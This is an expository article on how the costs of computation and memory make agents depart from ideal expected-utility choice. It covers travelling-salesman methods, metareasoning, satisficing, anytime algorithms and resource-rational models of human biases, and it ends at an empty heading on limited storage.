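# How the costs of storage and processing make an agent's behaviour depart from ideal goal pursuit

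## What perfect pursuit of a goal would cost to compute

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. The standard theory of rational choice describes what an agent would do if it pursued its goal perfectly. Real agents often do something else, partly because finding the best action takes time and memory. A delivery driver may want the shortest route through her stops and know every road between them, but still drive a longer one because finding the shortest would take longer than the working day.

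Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this gap since the 1950s, usually under the name "bounded rationality". Some of the work is practical, since anyone who builds an agent has to decide how it should allocate limited computation. The rest aims to explain behaviour, because an onlooker who sees an agent miss the best action may wrongly conclude that it wants something else.

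### The ideal agent

Decision theory scores an action by its expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is in terms of the goal. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a \mid o) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a, o)\, U(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *o* is what the agent has observed so far, and *s* runs over the possible outcomes. An ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and it finds that action instantly and without using any resources.

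Suppose the driver can take a motorway or a back road and cares only about arriving early. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 80 when there is a jam, and on the evidence she has, the chance of a jam is one in five. Her expected time on the motorway is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 minutes, while the back road always takes 45. The motorway is therefore the ideal choice, even on a day when she ends up in a jam. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call this standard "perfect rationality" and point out that it does not require omniscience, because the agent calculates the expected result from its own beliefs.

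The sum is easy with two roads and three possible outcomes, but it becomes hard when each "action" is a whole plan, because the number of plans grows much faster than the number of things to plan for.

### Goal, program and architecture

To see where storage and processing come in, we have to distinguish the goal from the machinery that pursues it. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function is outside the agent and defines the problem the designer wants to solve. The program is the instructions that produce the agent's behaviour, and the architecture is the machine, with fixed speed and memory, that runs the program. For a route planner on a driver's phone, the goal is a short trip, the program is the route-finding code and the architecture is the phone.

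A program doesn't have to contain a statement of its goal. For example, a route planner may always pick the nearest remaining stop because its designer wanted short trips, even though none of its code refers to the total length of the trip.

The architecture can execute only a limited number of instructions in each time step. It then outputs an action, whether or not the program has reached a decision. If the program is still running, that action may be to do nothing. A slow computation therefore changes what the agent does, even if the final answer is flawless. The ideal agent has no such limit because its definition includes only a goal, observations and available actions, with no machine to run the computation.

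### The shortest round trip through 20 cities

The travelling salesman problem is a standard illustration of the storage and processing that perfect pursuit of a goal requires. The task is to find the shortest trip that visits each of 20 cities once and returns to the start, given the distance between every pair. The goal is clear and all the distances are known, so any difficulty lies in the computation.

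The obvious method is to check every trip. From the starting city there are 19 choices for the next stop, then 18, and so on, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders. Each trip appears twice, once in each direction, so there are about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ different trips. A machine that checks a billion trips a second needs nearly two years, or nearly 39 years with one more city. It needs very little memory, though, because apart from the map it has to hold only the trip it is checking and the best one so far.

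In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. Dallant and Kozma (2026) explain the observation behind it in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*. Whichever cities come first on the best trip, the trip must visit them in the best possible order, since a better order for that stretch would shorten the whole trip. Suppose the driver has visited ten cities after the start and is now in one of them. She could have visited the other nine in 362,880 different orders, but only the shortest matters for the rest of the trip. The Held–Karp method therefore stores only one number for that situation, the length of the shortest route.

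Write *T*(*S*, *c*) for the length of the shortest path that begins at the start, covers every city in the set *S* and ends at *c*. Then

$$T(S, c) = \min_{c'} \big[\, T(S \setminus \{c\},\, c') + d(c', c) \,\big]$$

where *d* is the distance between two cities and *c′* runs over the cities that could come just before *c*. The method works upwards from the smallest sets, looking up each earlier result where it needs it, and at the end adds the leg home.

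For *n* cities there are at most *n* × 2ⁿ such numbers, and each takes up to about *n* steps to compute. With 20 cities that is about 4.2 × 10⁸ steps, or less than half a second at a billion steps a second. The machine also has to store about 21 million partial results, which at eight bytes each take up some 170 megabytes. Any phone can hold that much. With 40 cities the same machine needs about 20 days, and it has to store about 4.4 × 10¹³ results, which take up some 350 terabytes. Dallant and Kozma remark that such memory needs are generally an even greater practical obstacle than the running time.

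The third method is a heuristic, a method that usually finds a good answer with little computation but does not guarantee the best answer, or any answer at all. The heuristic here is to go to the nearest unvisited city. The driver compares 19 distances at the first stop, 18 at the second and so on, for a total of 190, which she could do by hand.

| Method | Work, 20 cities | Storage, 20 cities | Work, 40 cities | Storage, 40 cities | Always the shortest trip? |
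|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every trip | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ trips | two trips | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ trips | two trips | yes |
| Held–Karp | 4.2 × 10⁸ steps | 21 million results | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps | 4.4 × 10¹³ results | yes |
| Nearest unvisited city | 190 comparisons | the trip so far | 780 comparisons | the trip so far | no |

An agent can to some extent trade memory for running time. In 1987, Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah found a method that uses very little memory, but its running time grows roughly as 4ⁿ, against 2ⁿ for Held–Karp. Dallant and Kozma's method lies in between, with memory that grows as about 1.41ⁿ and time that grows as about 2.53ⁿ. According to Miyamoto's *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026), nobody has found a way below 2ⁿ for the general problem on an ordinary computer. Miyamoto's quantum algorithm reduces the growth to about 1.71ⁿ, so each additional city still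 multiplies the work.

These growth rates are guarantees for every possible map, but particular maps can be far easier. According to a University of Waterloo chronology, Bellman thought in 1960 that computers of the time could handle up to 17 cities with his approach, and Held and Karp solved 13-city cases on an IBM 7090 in 1962. A year later, John Little and colleagues solved a set of 30-city problems with random distances by ruling out whole groups of trips at once. Their method has no comparable guarantee for hard maps, so a designer who uses it is assuming that such maps won't come up.

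### Why the trip alone does not reveal the goal

The nearest-city rule can miss the shortest route even on very small maps. Suppose three customers live on a straight road that runs through the depot, 1 km east, 3 km west and 7 km east of it. The rule sends the driver to the nearest customer, then back west (4 km away, against 6 km for the far customer), then all the way east, then home. This route is 1 + 4 + 10 + 7 = 22 km long, while the shortest round trip is 20 km.

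A second driver can compute anything instantly but has a different goal. She wants to minimise her customers' total wait, however far she drives. If distance stands for time, the order near, west, far gives waits of 1, 5 and 15, a total of 21. Every other order gives at least 23, so she drives the same 22 km as the first driver.

An observer who sees only the trip cannot tell whether the driver wanted the shortest trip and used a method that needed little computation, or wanted something else and pursued it perfectly. Two such drivers would take different routes on some other map, and the time each took to decide would also be a clue. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires more evidence than a single choice.

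An agent might also miss the best action for several reasons besides the storage and processing needed to find it. The driver in the traffic jam lacked information. If a "departure" is a difference between what an agent does and what an ideal agent with the same goal and observations would do, her choice is not a departure, because the ideal agent would have sat in the same jam. A driver with a misprinted map has a false belief. Her choice may be perfect given that belief, but whether she departs from the ideal depends on whether she had already seen enough to know that the map was wrong. The driver who minimises waiting has a different goal, so she departs only from the ideal for a goal she doesn't have.

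One way to separate these cases is to ask what would change the behaviour. A traffic report would help the first driver, and a corrected map would help the second. More time or a faster phone would help the driver limited by storage or processing, if her program can use it. None of these would make the driver with another goal want a shorter trip. In practice the causes overlap. Someone who holds all the premises but never draws the conclusion in effect lacks information because of the time and processing that reasoning takes.

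### Computable behaviour and feasible behaviour

The machine that checks every trip finds the shortest one, but only two years after the parcels were due. Russell and Subramanian call this kind of agent calculatively rational: it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on computational limits, gives the example of an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what the best thing to do was ten minutes ago. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, acts as well as possible at every instant, even while a real machine would still be computing.

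Behind this lies a distinction between two senses in which a machine "can" do something. A pattern of behaviour is computable if some program eventually gives the right output. It is feasible, for a given architecture, if some program on that architecture gives the right output at the right moment. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, where *M* is the architecture, 𝓛 the set of programs it can run, and Agent(*l*, *M*) the behaviour that program *l* produces on it,

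$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \,\}$$

Far fewer patterns of behaviour are feasible than are computable, and the ideal agent's behaviour is usually infeasible outside trivial environments.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game. It will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. An ideal tournament player would maximise its expected points within the time limit, whereas this program keeps searching after its time runs out, and so loses games even though every move it had planned was correct. One response, suggested by Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman in 1987, is to restrict attention to problems simple enough that a program which eventually finds the right choice also finds it in time. Russell and Subramanian instead ask for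 the best program that a given machine can run, which they call bounded optimal.

Tasks less specialised than chess and delivery routes can also take too much computation to do perfectly. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) considers keeping one's beliefs consistent, which theories of rationality commonly take for granted. Checking 138 beliefs two at a time would take little computation, since they make only 9,453 pairs, but it would miss some contradictions. "The key is in the car or the house", "it is not in the car" and "it is not in the house" contradict one another only when all three are taken together. A complete check by truth table goes through every combination of true and false, and 138 logically independent propositions have more than 3 × 10⁴¹ combinations.

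Cherniak imagined a computer that tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent by checking every combination of truth values, each in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ combinations, which is enough for 137 propositions but not 138. Each additional proposition doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more proposition in the same time.

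The estimate is for one crude method, and cleverer programs can check many large sets of statements quickly when the statements have helpful structure. For the general case, however, a well-known conjecture, the Strong Exponential-Time Hypothesis, implies that no method can reduce the base of the 2ⁿ growth below 2. Cherniak adds a stricter limit. The usual picture of a rational agent assumes that it can tell whether any given sentence follows from any given premises. For first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some" to simple true-or-false statements, Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this, so part of the traditional ideal cannot be computed even with unlimited time.

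Philosophers dispute whether this discredits the ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out the usual defence, which compares the ideal agent to a physicist's frictionless plane. Nobody expects to find one, but it shows what real cases approximate. One objection is that physicists later add friction back, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Another appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", under which no one has a duty to be consistent across 138 beliefs. Both objections count against requiring agents to meet the ideal, but much less against using it to measure how far they fall short, since one can say that a 22 km trip is 2 km too long without blaming the driver.

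### How the limits entered the theory of choice

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon brought these limits into the theory of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which grew out of a RAND Corporation draft about organisms "of limited computational ability" (Simon, 1953). Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and calculates which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when making complex choices.

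Simon proposed treating the chooser's limits as part of the problem. An animal's running speed restricts what it can do, but nobody calls the animal irrational for failing to run faster. Simon argued that limits on computing capacity can be counted as constraints in the same way, so that some of what theorists call the "environment" of a choice lies inside the organism itself. According to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted his 1955 paper, the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

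Simon also tried to measure how much computation a chooser could avoid. From a position in the middle of a chess game, eight further moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won game, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried. Simon acknowledged that the shortcut works only if enough of the positions that are really won also look won to the player. Russell and Subramanian credit this research with describing how people and organisations decide, but think it never became a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

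## When it pays to stop thinking and act

A chess player who uses Simon's shortcut stops searching long before she has examined every continuation. Any agent short of time must repeatedly choose whether to keep working out which action is best or to stop and act. Because thinking uses time and processing, even an agent with a perfectly clear goal can do better by acting while it is still unsure. If thinking used neither, the agent would have no reason to stop before it knew the best action.

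### What a further step of thinking is worth

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth either 4 or 14, and the agent considers these equally likely. It already has the facts that determine B's value, but it would have to do a calculation to work that value out. B's expected value is 9, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10.

If the agent calculates first, half the time it finds that B is worth 14 and takes B. The other half it finds that B is worth 4 and stays with A, which is worth 10. Its expected result is ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than it would get by taking A immediately. If the calculation uses up 3 units of value, the agent should take A immediately, because calculating first would leave it with 9 on average.

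If the limited agent acts without further thought, it will be wrong half the time. An ideal agent would take B whenever B is worth 14. The limited agent doesn't, so it loses 4 in each of those cases. This is an average loss of 2 per decision, still less than the 3 it would lose by thinking long enough to avoid the mistakes.

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from a further step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes the one-step version, which goes back to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, as

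$$\mathrm{mVOC}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\,\big] - \kappa$$

Here *s*ₜ is the agent's state of mind after *t* steps, *V* is the expected utility of stopping there and taking the action that looks best, and κ is the cost of one more step. In the example, *V* is 10 now and 12 on average after the calculation. With κ = 3, the value of the calculation is 12 − 10 − 3 = −1.

A computation has a positive value only if it might change what the agent does. Had B been worth either 4 or 9, the agent would still have learned B's exact worth from the calculation, but it would have taken A in any case. The value of a computation also depends on the stakes. If we multiply every payoff in the original example by ten, the calculation is worth 20, well above its cost of 3. An agent can therefore take less care over small decisions than over large ones without any change in its goal.

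In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of outside information, such as a traffic report. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends Howard's approach to information that comes from thinking.

### Stopping at the first good-enough option

Most agents have more than two options and have to find them before choosing. Simon proposed satisficing for this case. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, trace the word to "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it.

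Suppose a route planner produces one random route at a time and gives each a score, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. Producing and scoring a route costs 2 points of delay. If the planner already has a route that scores *a*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *a*)/100, and by (100 − *a*)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more route is therefore

$$\frac{(100-a)^2}{200}$$

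The expected gain from trying one more route equals the 2 points deducted for trying it when the aspiration level, *a*, is 80. The planner should therefore take the first route that scores 80 or more, which takes five attempts on average. If the deduction were 8 points, the best aspiration level would drop to 60. The planner should accept a route scoring 81 even though better routes exist, because looking for one would lose more points on average than it would gain.

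In Simon's account, the agent raises its aspiration level when good options are easy to find and lowers it when they aren't. This requires much less knowledge than this calculation, which depends on knowing how the scores are spread. But an agent that starts with the wrong level may accept a poor option or waste a long time before it adjusts.

There is some evidence that people satisfice when it is the best strategy. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a program that searches for the best decision strategy under given costs. One task was to choose among several bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The top payoff was $0.25, reading a payoff cost the equivalent of $0.01, and one colour was much likelier than the others. The best strategy was to read each bet's payoff for the likeliest colour only, and to take the first bet that offered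 about $0.16 or more. Nobody had described this strategy before, and a later experiment found that people used it very often in the environments where it was best.

### Answers that improve with time

Many programs hold a single answer and keep improving it. A route planner might start with the nearest-city trip and then swap the order of stops whenever a swap makes the trip shorter. In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called such a program an anytime algorithm. One can interrupt it at any moment and get an answer, which tends to be better the longer the program has run. The Held–Karp method is not an anytime algorithm, because it doesn't produce a complete trip until its last step.

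To decide when to interrupt a program, an agent needs the program's performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (first presented in 1987), Horvitz (2013) complained that complexity theorists had looked almost exclusively at how long programs take to finish. An agent under time pressure needs to know how good an answer it can have by the time it must act.

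Suppose the driver's first route takes 20 minutes longer than the best one, and each minute of planning halves that difference. She cannot drive while the phone is planning.

| Minutes of planning | Extra minutes of driving | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The driver should leave after four minutes, with a route that is still a little too long. If frozen food were thawing on the loading dock, so that a minute's delay at the depot did as much harm as three minutes on the road, she should leave after two.

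Dean and Boddy were mainly interested in agents with several problems to solve and one processor. Suppose the phone also has to plan for a second van, whose first route is only 8 minutes too long, and each minute of computation again halves the excess. The first minute of computation should go to the first van, where it takes 10 minutes off the route. The second should too, because it takes off 5 minutes there and would take off only 4 for the second van. The third should go to the second van, where it takes off 4 minutes instead of 2.5. Giving each minute to whichever problem gains most works here because every minute spent on a problem gains less than the one before. This rule can fail for a program that makes no progress for a long time and then suddenly finds the answer.

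A performance profile is only an average, and a particular run may go much better or worse. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein studied how an agent should check on a program's progress and revise its stopping time, given that each check also takes time. Zilberstein and Russell had earlier studied programs that need to know their time limit in advance. An agent can run such a program for 1 second, then start again with 2, then 4, then 8, and keep the last finished answer. If the agent is interrupted after the first run finishes, that answer is at least as good as the one the program would have given with a quarter of the elapsed time.

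### Choosing which computation to do

An agent can also decide what to think about, and when to stop, as it goes along, which is called metareasoning. The statistician I. J. Good gave the general standard by distinguishing "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility ignoring the cost of deliberation, from "type II" rationality, which maximises it after subtracting that cost. The agent that took A without calculating was type II rational but not type I rational.

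Horvitz built the same idea into programs that advise doctors. He divided the value of running a program into the benefit of a better-informed decision and the harm done by the computation itself, mostly through delay. He pointed out that under time pressure a heuristic can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when everyone knows its answer won't be the best. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections that made no such calculation. It could not reach a decision until laboratory results came back, which might take 48 hours, while a doctor often has to treat the patient at the first signs of bacterial growth.

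At every moment, Russell and Wefald's agent chooses between acting and carrying out one of several computations. *Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) treats this choice as a decision problem. The agent's state is what it currently believes, each computation changes those beliefs, and one further move ends deliberation and takes the action that looks best. Here, the value of a computation is the expected improvement if the agent carries it out and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. The agent stops deliberating when no computation has a positive value.

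This is very hard to calculate because it assumes that the agent "continues in the best possible way", so Russell and Wefald's practical methods look just one step ahead. They can go badly wrong when calculations are useful only in combination. Suppose B is worth 14 if the results of two yes-or-no calculations agree and 4 if they differ, and that all combinations are equally likely. After one calculation, B is still equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, so the agent would still take A. One calculation alone therefore gains nothing, but the two together raise the expected result from 10 to 12, as before. If each calculation takes 0.5 off the result, doing both leaves the agent 1 better off, but an agent that looks just one step ahead values each at −0.5 and never starts.

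*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) credits Nicholas Hay and colleagues, among others, with pointing out this difference between what a computation is worth immediately and what it makes possible later. Hay and Russell (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, the posted version of work from 2012, also showed that the best policy need not reach a decision in every case, even though every step has a cost. The average amount of computation is still limited, because the agent cannot expect to gain more than complete knowledge is worth. In the example, complete knowledge is worth 2 and each step costs 0.5, so the best policy takes at most four steps on average, but this does not limit the length of every single run.

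One-step methods still beat no metareasoning in many tasks, and other methods look more than one step ahead. A "blinkered" policy considers long series of computations, but only about one option at a time, so it would find the pair in the example. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the full value by mixing the value of one step, which is too low in cases like this, with the value of complete knowledge, which is too high. Both are easier to compute than the full value. Their program did about as well as the blinkered policy on simple decisions, and on planning problems it beat both the one-step rule and a generalised version of the blinkered policy.

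### Does deciding how long to think take more thinking?

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should think before it acts only when the thinking is worth the resources it uses, then apparently it should first work out whether the thinking is worth it, then whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on for ever. This regress objection seems to show that an agent that tried to be rational in Good's second sense would never act.

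The regress rules out an agent that justifies every step of its thinking by a further step, but an agent can still gain from a limited amount of metareasoning. Suppose the calculation about action B costs 1 in half of all cases and 3 in the other half. An agent that always calculates gets 12 − 2 = 10 on average, and an agent that never does also gets 10. One that calculates only when the cost is 1 gets 11 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 10.5. Checking the cost first is worthwhile as long as the check costs less than 0.5. If it costs 0.1, the agent can check every time. Thinking further about whether to check could save at most that 0.1, so the agent loses very little by not doing it.

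Evidence from working programs supports this reply. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* describes optimal metareasoning as intractable, but reports that some metareasoning can do better than either extreme. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) studied a program that must decide which measurements to make before it chooses an action. They replaced careful estimates of each measurement's value with crude ones, which saved a good deal of computation, and the final decisions were only slightly worse.

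Another reply is that an agent can do most of the metareasoning in advance. Lieder suggests that people learn from experience which features of a problem predict how well each mental strategy will work and how long it will take. They can then pick a strategy with a quick weighted sum, much as an experienced driver knows without thinking which trips are worth planning. Callaway and colleagues found their trained program useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted the time it spent on metareasoning. Training also takes time and computation, so it is worthwhile only if the agent meets enough similar problems.

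These replies show that the regress can stop at a habit or a built-in rule, which may be a good one, but none of them establishes how much thinking is optimal for an agent. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality compares whole programs by how well they perform with all their thinking time included, so the agent doesn't have to justify the rule at all.

### Deciding from a few mental samples

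If people stop thinking when more thought is no longer worthwhile, some of their mistakes should look like the results of unfinished computations. Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum developed this idea in *One and Done?* (2014). They started from evidence that people often seem to decide using one or a few "samples", which are possible answers that come to mind roughly in proportion to how likely the person thinks they are. They mainly calculated how many samples a person should take, rather than running a new experiment.

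Suppose someone must choose between two answers, and the evidence makes one 70% likely to be right. An ideal agent always picks that one and is right 70% of the time. A person who goes with a single sample picks it only 70% of the time, so they are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Going with the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and of five samples to 63%.

Each sample takes time that the person could spend on the next choice. Suppose right answers earn a fixed reward, wrong ones earn nothing, and carrying out a choice takes as long as drawing ten samples. In the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples, a person who draws one sample per choice makes about 91 choices and gets 53 right, while a person who draws three makes 77 and gets 47 right. If only the time needed to act changes, one sample per choice is best whenever acting takes between about 7 and 33 times as long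 as drawing a sample. If acting takes 100 times as long, seven samples are best.

A person who uses one sample chooses each answer with about the probability she gives it of being right. Psychologists call this probability matching and had long regarded it as an error, since always choosing the likelier answer would score better. Vul and colleagues show that it can be the best policy over many choices. Their calculation does not show that people match probabilities for this reason, since someone who wrongly expects a pattern in a random sequence and keeps trying to guess it may behave the same way.

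Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives a more general reason for limited agents to use samples. An investor, for example, may know how a company's condition affects its published accounts, and have to reason back from the accounts to a decision. Liu proved that no reasonably fast method always finds the best decision in such problems, unless one action is best whatever the company's condition. The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, and holds even if the accounts can contain only two possible messages. But if there are few possible messages and the investor will settle for a high chance of doing nearly as well as possible on average, they can simulate the process many times and count the results. Halving the allowed shortfall takes about four times as many samples, so the early samples bring most of the benefit.

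Time pressure also changes people's choices in a way that fits unfinished computation. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, had people solve combinatorial puzzles under different time limits and fitted a model from a family in which

$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}$$

*P*₀ is the person's habitual pattern of choices, *U* is the utility of each choice, and β grows with the resources available. At β = 0 the person follows habit. Suppose she habitually chooses the worse of two options four times out of five, and the better option's utility is higher by 1. At β = 3, she chooses the better one 83% of the time. Ortega and Stocker found that people gradually fell back on their learned patterns as resources became tighter.

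### Anchoring as early stopping

In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. This is an example of anchoring, in which a person's estimate ends up too close to a number they happened to have in mind.

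Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Goodman modelled anchoring as a calculation that people stop early because continuing isn't worth the time. The person starts from the anchor and makes partly random adjustments. In a simulation with 250 adjustments, the starting point no longer affected the estimate. The best number of adjustments was much smaller because each one takes time, so the final estimates were still biased towards the anchor.

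In a simplified example, a person's first guess is 50 too low, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. She loses one point for each unit of error in her final estimate and two points for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces her error by 10, saving 10 points. The second saves 8, and the ninth would save only 1.7, less than the two points she would lose by making it. She should therefore stop after eight, with her estimate still 8.4 too low. If she lost four points for each adjustment, she should stop after five, with her estimate 16.4 too low. If she instead lost two points for each unit of error and still two for each adjustment, she should make eleven adjustments and end up 4.3 too low.

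The model therefore predicts that anchoring increases with the penalty for taking time and decreases with the penalty for errors. Lieder and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments, one with anchors that people generated themselves and one with anchors that the experimenters provided. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the researchers changed the penalties and the bias moved in the predicted direction. It doesn't establish that people choose the exact number of adjustments that is optimal under the model.

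Lieder gives a similar explanation of why people overestimate the frequency of extreme events such as terrorist attacks. A person who can run only a few mental simulations before deciding does better to simulate important outcomes more often than they happen. In his model, the chance of simulating an outcome is proportional to its probability times the distance between its utility and the average. If one outcome has a 1% chance and is 99 units worse than average, and another has a 99% chance and is 1 unit better, the products are equal, so the person should imagine the rare disaster half the time. She can then give it less weight in her final estimate, but with few simulations some of the bias remains. As the model predicts, people's errors in judging frequencies grew with how extreme the events seemed to them.

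If these biases come from a trade-off, people should also get better at making it with practice. In three further experiments, people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, those who began by thinking too much learned to think less, and people learned to choose strategies that suited the task.

### Slow changes of belief and other recent tests

People also tend to change their minds too little when they see new evidence. The standard experiment uses two bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and the other 30%, and someone picks a bag at random and draws a red chip. The probability that the chip came from the mostly red bag is 70%, but people typically give a lower figure.

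Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, explain this as the result of a cost on changing one's beliefs. Their agent wants its new belief *q*ₜ to be close to the correct one, *p*ₜ, but pays λ for every unit of distance from its old belief, *q*ₜ₋₁. It minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

where *D*ₖₗ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is to multiply the old belief by the likelihood of the evidence, *L*ₜ, raised to a power below 1:

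$$q_t \propto L_t^{\,1/(1+\lambda)}\; q_{t-1}$$

With λ = 0, this is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update on evidence. With λ = 1, the power is ½, and the person who sees a red chip becomes about 60% sure instead of 70%, in effect stopping partway between their old belief and the correct one.

In a meta-analysis of eight papers, Zhu and colleagues found an average weight of 0.47 on new evidence and 0.90 on prior beliefs, where Bayes' rule requires 1 for both. Their own reanalysis of 127 observations from four papers gave 0.33 and 0.95. The low weight on evidence fits the model, but the model also predicts a weight of exactly 1 on prior beliefs, which the meta-analysis's 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 excludes. The low weight on evidence also has older explanations, such as that people misjudge how informative the chips are or are reluctant to report extreme probabilities. The longer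 *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2026) extends the analysis and connects it to several models of how people might carry out the approximation.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports an experiment on how people spend effort within a task. Seventy people learned how the properties of flasks affected one another, and chose at each step how finely to observe them. Under the resource-rational model, a medium level of detail was best because it was enough for the goal without too much noise. People chose medium on 43% of decisions, fine on 38% and coarse on 19%, so their preference was in the predicted direction but fairly weak. People who more often chose medium reached more goals in fewer steps.

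Wang reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The pattern reverses when comparing different puzzles, because hard puzzles both take longer and defeat more people. Wang explains the same-puzzle result by suggesting that people give up early when they see little prospect of progress and continue when they see more. Some failures fit this well, since people typically made 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. However, the data do not identify the participants, so it may simply be that more able or more motivated people both persist and succeed. The language models Wang examined reasoned for longer on these puzzles when they failed.

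### Can a theory with adjustable costs be wrong?

The most common objection to this approach is that the researcher chooses the costs. Taking A without calculating is the best choice if the calculation costs more than 2, and calculating is best if it costs less, so a researcher who sets the cost after seeing what the agent did can call either choice rational.

As Lieder describes resource-rational analysis, the researcher states the problem that a mental process solves, assumes a set of possible methods and their costs, works out which method makes the best use of limited resources, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they disagree, the researcher may revise the assumptions about the problem or the costs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so researchers need some such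 principle as the assumption that people use their resources well to narrow the choice. But this assumption narrows the choice only if researchers base the costs on something besides the behaviour itself.

Some of the published fits don't meet this condition. Zhu and colleagues reproduced how children's reasoning gets closer to Bayes' rule with age by assuming that the cost of computation falls in equal steps from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults. They did not measure those costs, so the result shows only that falling costs could explain the trend. The form of the cost matters as well as its size. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* compares two agents that judge a coin's bias from a series of flips, one for which precise beliefs are costly and one for which unpredictable beliefs are costly. The first overestimates small probabilities, while the second underestimates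 them. A researcher can therefore explain either error by choosing the form of the cost after seeing the data, but choosing it beforehand makes a prediction that could easily fail.

Researchers can answer this objection by fixing or manipulating the costs, as in the anchoring experiments. Even when a cost is unknown, we can make predictions across several choices if we assume that it stays the same. An agent that refuses to do a calculation worth 2 should also refuse an equally long one worth 1.5. If it regularly does the second and refuses the first, no constant cost of time explains its behaviour. Lieder also allows for the conclusion that people fall short, provided the assumed limits are realistic. In his study of choices between bets, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

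Some philosophers object to the conclusion rather than the method. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* argues that a model in which the mind only approximates Bayes' rule cannot show that people are rational in the Bayesian sense, however well it fits the data. A busy person may be sensible to stop thinking at 60% confidence when the evidence supports 70%, but her confidence is still lower than the evidence supports.

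Early stopping cannot easily explain some other errors. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, they usually judge the smaller one to be heavier. Experience should lead them to expect the larger one to be heavier, so someone who stopped partway between that expectation and the evidence would still judge the larger one a little heavier. In Zhu and colleagues' updating rule, no value of λ moves the belief past the evidence. A defender of the early-stopping explanation could change the assumed problem, for instance by supposing that people are judging density, but would then need independent evidence for the change.

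## What limited storage does to an agent's behaviour

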